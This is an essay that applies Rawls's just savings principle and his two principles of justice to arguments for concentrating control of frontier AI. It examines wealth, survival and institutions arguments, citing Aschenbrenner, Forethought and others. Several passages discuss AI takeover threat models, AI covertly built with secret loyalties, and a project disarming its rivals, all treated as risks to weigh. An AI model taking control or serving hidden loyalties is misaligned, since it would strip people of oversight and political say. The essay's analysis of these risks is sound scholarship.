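# Rawls's just savings principle and the case for concentrating control of AI for the sake of future generations

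## Rawls's two principles and the problem of saving for later generations

Justice between generations includes the question of whether a government may ask people alive today to accept unequal political power over artificial intelligence (AI) because their descendants will gain from it. Suppose a law puts the most capable AI systems in the hands of one company for fifty years, with no court or parliament able to overrule it. Its supporters argue that a single company will make more progress than several competing ones, and that people born a century from now will be richer and healthier as a result. Citizens alive today would lose their say for the sake of people who cannot be consulted because they are not yet born.

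The best-known tools for judging such a bargain come from *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the revised edition of the American philosopher John Rawls's 1971 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* credits him with the first systematic account, within a theory of justice, of what the living owe to future people. His account centres on the just savings principle, a rule about what each generation must put aside for those who follow.

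No published work seems to apply the just savings principle to control of AI. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) applies Rawls's two general principles of justice to AI, as part of a survey of what several philosophical traditions imply for it. Kobayashi discusses just saving in a 2023 essay in *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, a series from a Japanese economic research institute, but his cases are global warming and public debt. The steps from Rawls's text to AI are not Rawls's own, so a reader can accept his theory and still dispute them.

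### The original position and the two principles

Rawls starts from a thought experiment called the original position, in which people choose the principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. He calls this restriction on their knowledge the veil of ignorance. They do not know their class, talents, religion or aims, whether they are cautious or fond of risk, how rich their society is, or which generation they belong to. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and politics. The veil prevents people from tailoring the principles to their own advantage. A man who knew that he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, and a man who knew that he was poor would probably propose the opposite.

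The choosers need not be altruistic. Each wants as much as possible of the things that are useful whatever their plans turn out to be, which for Rawls are chiefly rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Because they all lack the same information, they have nothing to bargain with. As Tremmel (2013) stresses, the veil sets up a choice rather than a negotiation, and the reasoning of any one chooser can stand for that of all.

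The meeting is hypothetical, and Rawls does not claim that it binds anyone as a signed contract would. He uses it to filter arguments. A person can enter the original position at any time by using only reasons that would still count if she did not know her own place. Rawls also checks the results against firm convictions, such as the injustice of religious intolerance, and is prepared to revise either the convictions or the results. Under the fifty-year law, the founder of the favoured company would have to defend the law as someone who might turn out to be a shopkeeper with no shares in the company, or that shopkeeper's great-granddaughter.

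The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the choosers in the original position as comparing the main conceptions of justice from political philosophy. One is utilitarianism, which holds that the best arrangement has the greatest sum (or average) of welfare. Rawls argues that the choosers would reject it because none of them has a reason to accept a lasting loss merely to raise the total. They would instead choose two principles. In the final wording of 1999, the first gives every person "an equal right to the most extensive total system of equal basic liberties" that everyone else can also enjoy. The second requires social and economic inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, consistent with the just savings principle", and to be attached to positions for which everyone can compete on fair terms.

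The requirement about the least advantaged is the difference principle. It lets a surgeon earn more than a porter if the higher pay, through its effects on the whole economy, leaves the worst-off group better off than any alternative would. The savings principle appears in the same clause of the second principle, as a limit on the difference principle.

By basic liberties Rawls means a definite list and not freedom in general. On it are:

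- the right to vote and to hold public office
- the freedom to speak and to assemble
- freedom of thought and of conscience
- the integrity of the person, which rules out physical assault and psychological oppression
- the right to hold personal property, and freedom from arbitrary arrest and seizure

Rawls deliberately leaves some familiar freedoms off his list of basic liberties, such as owning the means of production and unrestricted freedom of contract. A society may grant or withhold them, depending on its circumstances, without violating the first principle.

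Rawls gives the first principle lexical priority over the second, which means that the second counts only once a society has satisfied the first. In an example close to the AI case, he imagines people who seem willing to forgo certain political rights when the economic returns are significant, and says that the ranking rules out this kind of exchange. He allows exceptions in hard circumstances, but his priority rules require them to be justified by gains to liberty, not gains in wealth.

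People with equal legal rights can still have very unequal political influence. Rawls therefore adds a guarantee of the fair value of the political liberties, meaning that citizens of similar ability and motivation should have roughly the same chance of holding office and influencing politics, whatever their wealth or class. People with greater private means can steer public debate, which in time gives them more influence over legislation, and they can then use the state and its law to keep that advantage. Rawls thinks universal suffrage is too weak to counter this when private donors fund parties and elections, and he suggests funding parties publicly and spreading property widely.

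*The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)* compares the 1999 text with Rawls's later restatement, which guarantees the fair value of the political liberties "and only those liberties". The guarantee does not cover inequality in what people get out of religious liberty, such as a rich believer may have over a poor one by being able to pay for pilgrimages, but a similar inequality in the power to shape laws breaches the first principle.

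### Why the difference principle cannot settle saving

Rawls comes to saving through the practical question of how high to set the social minimum, the level of income and support below which society lets nobody fall. Under the difference principle, society should raise the minimum as long as doing so improves the prospects of the worst off. But a society cannot invest the money it pays out in transfers. Tremmel observes that, without a further rule, the choosers could support the poor of their own generation by failing to save for the next.

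The difference principle cannot supply that further rule, even though future people can be poor too, because benefits pass only from earlier generations to later ones. Among contemporaries, those who gain from an inequality can compensate those who lose by it, through taxes for instance, but later people can do nothing to help the poorest members of an earlier generation.

A made-up example shows how the difference principle, applied across generations, blocks saving. Suppose the poorest group in each of three successive generations has 10 units of the goods the theory counts. If the first generation gives up 1 unit, and investment turns it into 3 extra units for each of the other two, the groups have 9, 13 and 13. The total rises from 30 to 35, but the lowest figure falls from 10 to 9, and later generations cannot transfer anything back to make up the loss. A rule that considers only the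 lowest position therefore forbids the investment. The second generation, still at 10, faces the same choice and is also forbidden to invest, so a poor society stays poor. Rawls concludes that the difference principle entails either no saving at all or too little for people to exercise all the equal liberties effectively. The effect on liberty troubles him more than any comforts that descendants would miss.

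This result holds only if later people are no worse off than earlier ones. Kobayashi says that Rawls derives the savings rule from the difference principle, because choosers who fear being born into the generation that climate change hits hardest would agree to limit the damage. This misreads Rawls, who says outright that saving needs some other treatment. But the mistake is easy to make in the climate case, where the worst-off generation is a later one and protecting it does require sacrifice now. If AI makes our descendants rich, as some people promise, the situation is reversed, and the difference principle gives the living no reason to sacrifice anything.

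Maximizing total welfare across all generations would instead require too much saving. Mogensen's *The good news about just saving* cites a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which the optimal saving rate is at least two thirds of output.

The one-way flow of benefits reflects a one-way relation of power. Power among contemporaries shifts, so people who are stronger today may need their neighbours' help tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the imbalance between the living and remote future people is permanent. The living can use up resources, narrow the options of those who come later, and affect how many of them will exist, if any. Remote descendants can do nothing comparable in return. Citizens who gave up their say over AI for the sake of future generations would therefore be making something closer to a gift than a loan, because those generations could not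 give them anything back.

Rawls reports that the Russian writer Alexander Herzen called human development a kind of chronological unfairness, since those who live later profit from their predecessors' labour without making the same sacrifices. Immanuel Kant found it disconcerting that earlier generations should carry their burdens only for the sake of later ones, and that only the last generation should have the good fortune to live in the finished building.

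Rawls finds these feelings natural but misplaced. Generations follow one another, and economic benefits pass only from earlier to later ones. Nobody can alter this natural fact, so only the way institutions deal with it can be just or unjust. Rawls also answers Kant's worry by denying that the last stage of society gives the earlier ones their meaning. Each generation has its own aims and is no more subordinate to another than one citizen is to another.

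This reply seems right but limited. Rawls concedes that the earliest generations may not gain from saving, since they give without having received, so Herzen's complaint still applies to them. The reply also doesn't justify a government in making the burden heavier than necessary. People, not the passage of time, determine who controls AI, by passing laws, buying companies or failing to do either. An arrangement that burdens the living and benefits their descendants is therefore institutional, and Rawls thinks institutions can be just or unjust.

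Rawls's just savings principle sets how much each generation must save for later ones so that people can build and keep just institutions. Each generation owes a fair share of this burden, and the difference principle governs only what remains after that share. *The Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics* identifies the aim of just institutions and the fair division of the burden as Rawls's contribution to a subject that economists had mostly treated as a search for the best rate of saving.

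### Political power and power over a technology

The fifty-year law would create concentrated AI control, meaning that one company, government or small coalition decides how to build and use the most capable AI, and others cannot effectively check it. Both conditions must hold, so a company with the best system does not have concentrated control if courts can stop it or if rivals are close enough behind that its customers can leave. Nor does a ministry that runs every large data centre in the country, as long as voters and judges can overrule it and make it obey. Some cases will be borderline because checks vary in strength.

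Such control can rest on formal political power, meaning votes, offices and the authority that public rules confer. It can also rest on private power over a technology, which comes from owning the machines and models or employing the few people who understand them. Rawls's theory treats these two kinds of power differently. A statute that gave AI engineers two votes each, or barred everyone else from the offices that govern AI, would violate the first principle by making a basic liberty unequal. Under lexical priority, no predicted gain in wealth could justify it.

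It is less clear whether a company that merely owns the leading AI system violates the first principle. Every citizen still has one vote and may still stand for office. The company cannot claim a basic liberty to keep the system, because Rawls's list of basic liberties does not include private ownership of the means of production. The answer then depends mostly on the fair value of the political liberties. Rawls worried that concentrated wealth would let a small part of society control the economy and, indirectly, political life. He favoured arrangements that spread capital widely from the start, including what he called a property-owning democracy. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* applies that idea to the proceeds of AI, and contrasts it with a welfare state that tops up incomes but often leaves concentrated wealth and the resulting influence intact.

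It is less clear whether spreading the proceeds would be enough. A company could give shares to every household and still decide alone what its systems may do. Rawls's argument for equal participation starts from the state, which has final coercive authority over a territory and thereby affects people's prospects for life. A company that controlled the most capable AI might affect those prospects just as deeply without police of its own. If the argument rests on coercion, citizens need only an equal say over the government that regulates the company. If it rests on the lasting effect on people's lives, they also have a claim to some say over the company's decisions. Rawls's wording doesn't separate the two grounds, and he was writing about constitutions, where they usually occur together.

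A government can also control AI without changing the formal rules. An executive might hold the most capable systems in secret while elections go on as before. Rawls requires a legislature with real lawmaking powers, not just a forum where the executive explains its actions. A parliament that was briefed on AI but could change nothing would fail that requirement, even if every member had won a fair election.

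## Three arguments that concentrated AI control benefits later generations

The supporters of the fifty-year law promise wealth and health to people born a century from now. Others could defend concentrated AI control by promising that those people will exist at all, or that they will live in free countries. Rawls's principles treat a gain in wealth very differently from a gain in liberty, so a defender has to specify which benefit later people would get.

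Nobody seems to have published a full argument that the living should accept concentrated AI control for the sake of their descendants. The writers who come closest argue from national security or from the dangers of AI, and each would accept only some of the full argument's premises.

### The wealth argument

The simplest argument is that concentrated AI control will make later generations much richer. In its strongest form it has four premises:

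1. The most capable AI could make economies grow much faster than they do now.
2. One controller would get there sooner than several rivals, because it could pool their computers, money and researchers.
3. Growth compounds, and later generations inherit the capital and knowledge that it produces.
4. No arrangement that left citizens with more say over AI would make later generations nearly as rich.

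In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner supports the claim about growth. He thinks full automation of labour could plausibly push growth into the tens of percent a year. He concludes from this that the leading countries would soon outproduce everyone else in drones and missile interceptors. But he doesn't suggest that anyone should give up political power to make their descendants rich.

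The philosopher William MacAskill gives some support to the claim that one controller would be faster. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his tentative plan for the United States and its allies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Governments could pay for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would attempt, promise years ahead to buy chips, and commission power plants. Yet MacAskill wants the larger runs so that the project is far enough ahead to slow down when it needs to. He accepts the earlier arrival of AGI as a drawback of gaining that control, whereas in the wealth argument it is the benefit. He also lists reduced innovation among the disadvantages of replacing private companies with a single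 project.

Getting advanced AI sooner would not by itself make later generations *much* richer, as a made-up calculation shows. Suppose economies grow by 2% a year before advanced AI and by 10% a year after it, and a single controller brings the change forward by five years. Once both worlds have the technology, people in the faster one are about 46% richer at any given date. This percentage gap never widens, because both economies now grow at the same rate, and the slower world reaches any given level of wealth about four years later. A permanent difference in growth matters far more. An economy that grows by 3% a year for a century ends up about 2.7 times as large as one that grows by 2%. To promise that later generations will be *much* richer, a defender would have to explain why a single controller would keep growth higher permanently.

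*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, also opens with the hope that AI could help create a dramatically better future, without asking for sole control of that future. It then asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development.

### The survival argument

A defender can also claim that concentrated AI control lowers the risk that there are no later generations, or only ruined ones. This argument runs:

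1. Advanced AI could cause such a disaster, through weapons that it helps people to invent or because humans lose control of the AI itself.
2. Competition makes this more likely, since a developer who fears being overtaken will skimp on precautions.
3. A single controller with a clear lead could slow down at dangerous moments, protect its systems from theft and stop others from building their own.
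4. Treaties and ordinary regulation would come too late or fail to hold.

Most of this argument appears in *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner worries about the period when AI systems take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Developers might then need to stop for six months to check that they can still control their systems. He argues that they could do so with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead they would press on for fear of China. He thinks a treaty between the two countries would be unstable, because either could gain a decisive advantage within months by secretly breaking it. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that he doesn't adequately consider a pause and is too pessimistic about international collaboration. This objection matters here because, if a treaty could hold, citizens could get the same safety without giving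 up their say over AI.

Simple probability also seems to favour having fewer developers. If each project has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* projects does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, this chance is 2% for one project and about 9.6% for five. But *p* may depend on how projects are run. A single project that hurried to beat a foreign rival might run a risk of 10%, slightly more than the combined risk from five careful ones. The argument therefore depends on the single controller using its lead to proceed cautiously, which having fewer projects does not guarantee.

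MacAskill wants a monopoly for much the same reason that Aschenbrenner wants a lead. Under the Forethought plan, member countries would ban large training runs outside the project, at least for a time, so that the project would face less competitive pressure. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight.

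Whether this counts as concentrated AI control depends on where one lives. Germany would have some power to block a major decision, but Brazil or Nigeria would have almost none, since the founders together hold 67% of the shares, just enough to reach two-thirds without anyone else. MacAskill concedes that such a small membership is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

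### The institutions argument

The institutions argument says that concentrated AI control now is needed so that later generations can live under just institutions. Since Rawls's savings principle exists to build and keep such institutions, this is the argument that comes closest to his own terms. It needs these premises:

1. Free government may not survive the arrival of the most capable AI.
2. A dictator, or a company's owner, who got this AI first could make their rule permanent.
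3. A democratic government or coalition can prevent this only by taking control first.
4. Having taken control, it would keep its own institutions just and accept ordinary checks again once the danger had passed.

Aschenbrenner comes nearest to arguing that living citizens should lose political rights for the sake of later generations, though he does not go that far. In Situational Awareness he points out that no past dictatorship was permanent, and argues that robotic soldiers and police programmed to obey would end the risk of coups and uprisings. He describes the stakes as "whether freedom and democracy can survive for the next century and beyond". He says he values democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants a society that can still correct its mistakes.

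He sets out his remedy in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will run the development of AGI in some form, perhaps through a joint venture with AI laboratories and cloud companies. Otherwise, he argues, chief executives would command something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed at their first test. He calls his main claim a prediction and not a recommendation, though he also calls the project the only sane option. He expects Congress to be involved and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials, so the control he defends would be subject to outside checks.

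The two essays are in tension. A democratic government that led in AI could also build a perfectly obedient robotic army, which could not refuse an illegal order as a human general can. The technology that would make a foreign dictator's rule permanent would therefore also weaken the checks that Aschenbrenner trusts at home. This makes the argument for concentrated control depend heavily on the premise that the controller will later accept ordinary checks again.

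Other writers support parts of the argument. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If so, an authoritarian state is more likely to gain the lead through theft. The paper also notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem* summarises a 2026 essay on AI policy by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. According to Ojha, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to coordinate AI development, access to chips and safety standards. He also wants limits on governments at home, including restrictions on domestic autonomous weapons and a right for citizens to use AI when dealing with the state. The institutions argument needs limits like these, because the coalition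 could otherwise become the threat itself.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which considers how the first project to build AGI might become a world government, explicitly discusses future people. The project would decide whom its AI obeys. If the AI then improved quickly enough, the project could disarm its rivals, stop them from catching up, and choose whether to give any power back. The note favours a coalition of democracies over a government that represents everyone on Earth. One of its reasons is that most beings whose welfare matters are future beings, whom neither arrangement would represent. Another is that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while expanding from there to eight billion multiplies it by only about eighty.

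That reasoning works if the purpose of representation is to bring more moral outlooks into a decision, but less well if a vote also protects the person who casts it. A Kenyan whom the coalition leaves out loses that protection, no matter how many Canadians have it. Future people are absent from both arrangements, but that is no reason to exclude living people from one of them.

### One Western project or several

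All three arguments rest on the assumption that concentrating control would have the promised effects. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson give the most careful examination of that assumption in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where they ask what would change if the United States merged its AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Governments could regulate several companies instead, and competition improves safety in some ways, since companies scrutinise their rivals' systems and publish safety research to look responsible. A merger could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution. But China might centralise its own efforts in response, bureaucracy might slow the merged project, and a government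 that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

The effect on security is similarly uncertain. Anyone who steals a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, has the system. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more government help, but it would be a more valuable target and might provoke earlier attacks. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would be more likely to keep the weights from less capable thieves than from China, which would have the means and a stronger motive to steal them.

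They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No rival laboratory would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would work more closely with the government than any of several companies could. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, because companies sell good products cheaply and quickly when they fear losing customers. This also weakens the wealth argument, since people who cannot buy access to the most capable AI gain less from it. Forethought adds the danger of secret loyalties, where AI is covertly built to serve a particular person. Outsiders would find these harder to detect in a single project. The government could build checks and balances into the project, but it could also remove them later, whereas a company cannot simply remove its competitors.

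Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power, but they stress how unsure they are. They might be wrong about whether governments can secure several projects at once or regulate the race between them, and they think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. They also reject the idea that a single project is inevitable. Training costs may leave room for only a few developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can still cover their costs.

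Another objection, which depends less on forecasts, is that a dominant AGI project would resemble the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which offers its owner power over everyone else and which the wisest characters refuse to take. A project that could take over the world would leave everyone else dependent on its goodwill, and this wrongs them even if it treats them well, much as a kind master still wrongs a slave. Power on this scale also tends to corrupt. Most people behave decently partly because they need others' cooperation and have to live with their criticism, and an all-powerful project would face neither constraint. A single project could still turn out to be the least bad option, but on this view the wrong would remain and should count in the decision.

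One reply to both lines of criticism is that they give too little weight to the risk of AI systems themselves taking control. If that happens, it matters little how widely humans had shared power over AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single project lowers the risk of an AI takeover from 10% to 8% and raises the risk of permanent dictatorship from 3% to 8%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, the total risk rises from 13% to 16%. If the project instead lowers the takeover risk from 40% to 25%, with the same effect on dictatorship, the total falls from 43% to 33%. Forethought accepts that a single project could lower the total risk. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would, but they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intended) below 10%, and they have not modelled the comparison.

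This reply works only if a single project would lower the takeover risk substantially, and a project built to outrun China might not. A hybrid might also avoid some of the conflict. Forethought suggests that one project could do the basic training and safety testing, then be required to share models nearly as good as its best with many companies that would adapt and sell them, so the project would not decide alone how people used them.

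### Who controls frontier AI at the end of 2026

No one in the United States yet holds concentrated control of AI. A few competing companies build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and the checks on them are mostly voluntary. In September 2026 six firms signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December officials met the signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first compliance review by board committees by the end of January.

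The companies still make the largest decisions themselves. Anthropic, for example, was free to decide when to train its next model, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that it delayed the main training from November to January to strengthen its safeguards.

Several leaders of AI companies now want governments to restrain their companies. On 30 November Amodei proposed that the law require audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and that the government be able to block training or release. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports both proposals, and that the presidential adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford such rules and small ones can't. No new laws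 had passed by then. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the government has meanwhile set up a Super Intelligence Force, which has told laboratories to report incidents.

None of these proposals includes concentrating control of AI, and most would add a check that is now missing. Their effect would depend on the details. If Sacks is right about the costs, the rules could leave fewer companies in the market. An official who could block any training run would need checks of their own.

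### What a claim must specify

Phrases such as "a national AI project" or "AI for the benefit of humanity" are too vague for anyone to judge by Rawls's principles. A defender of concentrated AI control has to say:

- who holds the power, and who can remove them. A company answers to its shareholders, an elected government to voters, and the members of a coalition partly to one another.
- what the power covers. The sole right to train the largest models is narrower than the right to decide who may use them, or to put them in charge of an army.
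- how long it lasts, and who decides when it ends. MacAskill's draft treaty runs until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first, while Aschenbrenner expects private civilian uses once "the initial peril has passed", which leaves someone to judge when that is.
- what present people lose, and which people lose it. Losing a vote is different from losing a chance to start an AI company, and foreigners may lose more than citizens.
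- what later people gain compared with the likeliest alternative, and how probable the gain is. A comparison with the worst imaginable race would flatter almost any proposal.
- why nothing milder would do. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that does AI research, and another for a one-month American pause while countries draft treaties.

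The fifty-year law specifies who holds control and for how long, but the argument for it doesn't meet the requirement to rule out milder options. Even if one company would make more progress than several, that is a reason to let it build the most capable AI, but it doesn't explain why no court or parliament may overrule the company.

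## How much a generation owes the next, and when the duty ends

Rawls's savings principle limits what one generation owes the next, and he sets that limit well short of great wealth. Parents who could leave their children a fortune by living on bread and water do no wrong by eating properly. Even if the forecast behind the fifty-year law is right, and a single company would make people much richer a century from now, that would not by itself oblige anyone alive today to provide those riches.

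### The schedule of saving rates

Rawls thinks nobody can yet set a precise rate of saving, and he hopes only to rule out extremes. The people in the original position choose a schedule that assigns a rate, or a range of rates, to each level of wealth a society may reach. Poor societies need to save only a little, because what they put aside comes out of food and shelter. The rate rises as societies grow richer and saving becomes less of a hardship. Once just institutions are firmly established and citizens can make effective use of all their basic liberties, the required net saving falls to zero.

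Net saving is what a society adds to its capital after replacing whatever has worn out. A society whose net saving is zero therefore still has to repair its bridges and train new judges when the old ones retire.

The schedule below is invented, since Rawls gives no figures. Output is in arbitrary units per year, after replacement of worn-out capital.

| Stage | Output | Net saving rate | Net saving | Left to consume |
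|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence farming | 100 | 2% | 2 | 98 |
| Early industry | 300 | 8% | 24 | 276 |
| Mature industry, some liberties still weak | 800 | 12% | 96 | 704 |
| Just institutions secure | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 1,000 |

The mature industrial generation saves 48 times as much as the farmers and still has seven times as much left to consume. If a new technology later doubled output from 1,000 to 2,000, the required rate would stay at zero. (Rawls doesn't say whether the rate should drop suddenly, as it does here, or taper off.)

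The choosers must fill in this table without knowing which row they will live in. One of them might like to write 40% in the first row, hoping to be born later and benefit from it. But she might be a farmer living on 60 units, and Rawls thinks she could not accept such a rate in good faith. She would not want to write 0% in every row either, because then her predecessors would have saved nothing for her.

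To narrow the range of possible rates, Rawls asks the choosers to think about neighbouring generations. To set the rate for an early industrial society, a chooser considers how much she would set aside at that stage for her children and grandchildren, and how much she would feel entitled to claim from her parents and grandparents. If a rate seems fair from both sides, after allowing for the improvement in circumstances, it goes into the schedule of savings rates. No generation can then complain about another that kept to the schedule, however far apart they are.

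Rawls also defines the savings schedule from the standpoint of the least advantaged in each generation. These people rarely invest money themselves, but in his sense a cleaner saves when she accepts a policy that spends tax revenue on a technical college instead of on raising her income support. A sacrifice for the future that shareholders would hardly notice could therefore be too large if it fell on her.

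### What the saving is for

Rawls counts as capital both factories and machines and the knowledge, culture, techniques and skills that make just institutions and the fair value of liberty possible. By that definition, a country inherits capital when it inherits competent judges, or voters who know how to remove a government.

Rawls presents the savings principle as an interpretation of a duty that the choosers have already accepted, the natural duty to uphold and further just institutions. A natural duty binds people whether or not they have promised anything. The choosers first settle what just institutions are, then decide how generations should share the burden of building them. The process therefore has an end point, which it would lack if the aim were to maximize total welfare, since there could always be more welfare.

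Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, follows the economist Frédéric Gaspart and the philosopher Axel Gosseries in dividing saving into two phases. In the accumulation phase, a society must still add to its capital for the sake of justice. In the steady-state phase, it need only maintain what it has, and later generations have no claim in justice to live better than earlier ones. Picchio calls this account sufficientarian, meaning that each generation must leave enough, not as much as possible. Rawls held to this account in his later work, where he wrote that we should not rule out John Stuart Mill's idea of a just society whose real capital has stopped growing.

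Rawls says that the duty to save ends short of great abundance, at a stage when average income may not be very high. He thinks it is a mistake to believe that a just society "must wait upon a high material standard of life". He argues that people want meaningful work in free association with others, and that beyond some point wealth is more likely to hinder this than to help.

Many people would reject that last claim. A patient whose disease has no cure yet, for example, has good reason to want a richer and more inventive society. But the limit on saving doesn't depend on Rawls's view of wealth. Someone can think great wealth is very good and still deny that earlier, poorer people have a duty to provide it.

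Rawls states the limit explicitly later in the book. Once a generation has carried its part of the burden of making institutions just and liberty effective, "more cannot be required". He is answering people who think that very large long-term benefits make higher saving rates legitimate, a view that a defender of the wealth argument must also hold.

### How much a utilitarian would save

As Mogensen explains, Rawls was largely responding to a tradition in economics that began with Frank Ramsey in 1928 and looks for the saving rate that maximizes total welfare over time. A very simple model shows what worried him. It has three ingredients:

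- *r*, the return on capital. If *r* is 5%, then 100 units of capital produce 5 units of output a year. Output is always proportional to capital, so the hundredth machine is as useful as the first.
- *d*, the rate of pure time preference. This is the rate at which the calculation counts welfare for less merely because it comes later.
- *n*, the curvature of utility, which measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. When *n* is 1.5, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of a further unit to about 35% of what it was.

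Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, shows how these determine the best rate of growth. There are two reasons to consume a unit now instead of investing it. One is impatience, *d*. The other is that later people will be richer and so will get less out of the unit, which counts for *n* times the growth rate *g*. Society should go on saving until the return on investment exactly balances these reasons, so that *r* = *d* + *ng*. The best growth rate is therefore (*r* − *d*)/*n*. If society saves a share *s* of its output, its capital grows at the rate *sr*, and setting the two growth rates equal gives

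*s* = (*r* − *d*) / (*nr*).

If *d* is zero, the return cancels out and the best saving rate is 1/*n*. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, cites estimates that put *n* at 1.5 or less, which gives his saving rate of at least two thirds. He calls this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the living. Ramsey had already admitted that his rule required much more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

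The next table applies the formula with *n* = 1.5. The two returns stand for an ordinary economy and one in which AI has made capital four times as productive.

| Pure time preference | Best saving rate at *r* = 5% | Best saving rate at *r* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 1% | 53% | 63% |
| 2% | 40% | 60% |

With any positive time preference, more productive AI increases the share of output that the living must save. A modest time preference is a strong reason to consume now when investments return 5%, but a weak one when they return 20%.

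People would still consume more than before. In the bottom row, a society with 100 units of capital produces 5 units at the lower return, saves 2 and consumes 3. At the higher return, it produces 20, saves 12 and consumes 8. But it also gives up six times as much for people who will be far better off, since its economy grows by 12% a year and consumption doubles about every six years.

The model exaggerates by assuming a constant return on saving. Each extra machine usually adds less than the one before, partly because there are too few workers to run them all, and this weakens the case for saving as a society gets richer. If AI could do all the work, a shortage of workers would no longer limit the use of new machines, and a constant return would be less far-fetched than it is today.

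In Rawls's account, the return on capital affects only how soon a society reaches the point where required saving stops, not where that point is. The industrial society in the invented schedule, for example, produces 800 units and needs 1,000. It has to add 4,000 units of capital if new capital returns 5%, but only 1,000 if the return is 20%. So more productive AI reduces the total sacrifice that Rawls's principle requires, while it raises the utilitarian's demand or at best leaves it at two thirds.

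### Why Rawls refuses to discount later lives

Arrow concludes that the rate of pure time preference must be positive, and very tentatively suggests about 1%. He borrows a thought experiment from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, in which only the first generation can make an investment that costs it something and yields a small benefit to every later generation forever. If all generations count equally and there is no last one, the benefits always outweigh the cost, so however much the first generation gives up, it should give up more. Arrow finds that unacceptable, and thinks we can avoid it only by giving later welfare less weight. In the simple model, however, his 1% still leaves a saving rate of over half.

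Rawls rejects pure time preference. The choosers in the original position don't know when they will live, so they have no reason to favour one period over another. If people today count the next century for less because it is distant, people in the next century could count today for less with equal justification. But only the living can act on their preference, and Rawls considers it unjust for them to exploit their position in time.

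Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) point out in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* that, with a pure time preference of 2% a year, a life that begins 35 years from now counts for about half as much as an identical life that begins today. They regard this as discrimination by date of birth.

Rawls accepts other grounds for counting a later benefit for less, such as the chance that it never arrives. Chichilnisky and colleagues would weight each generation's welfare by the probability that humanity survives long enough for that generation to exist, given dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Rawls could allow this, because it discounts for risk rather than lateness. But it hardly lowers the saving rate unless the risk is large. Dasgupta reports that Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used a total time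 discount of 0.1% a year. At that rate, the formula still gives a saving rate of 65% when capital returns 5%.

Rawls also objects to using time preference as a corrective. He grants that a utilitarian who discounts the future may arrive at a tolerable rate of saving. But time preference has no moral appeal of its own, and he takes the need for it as a sign that the theory began from the wrong principle. An economist who adjusts *d* until the result looks right is relying on a prior judgement about how much sacrifice is too much, which the theory was supposed to supply.

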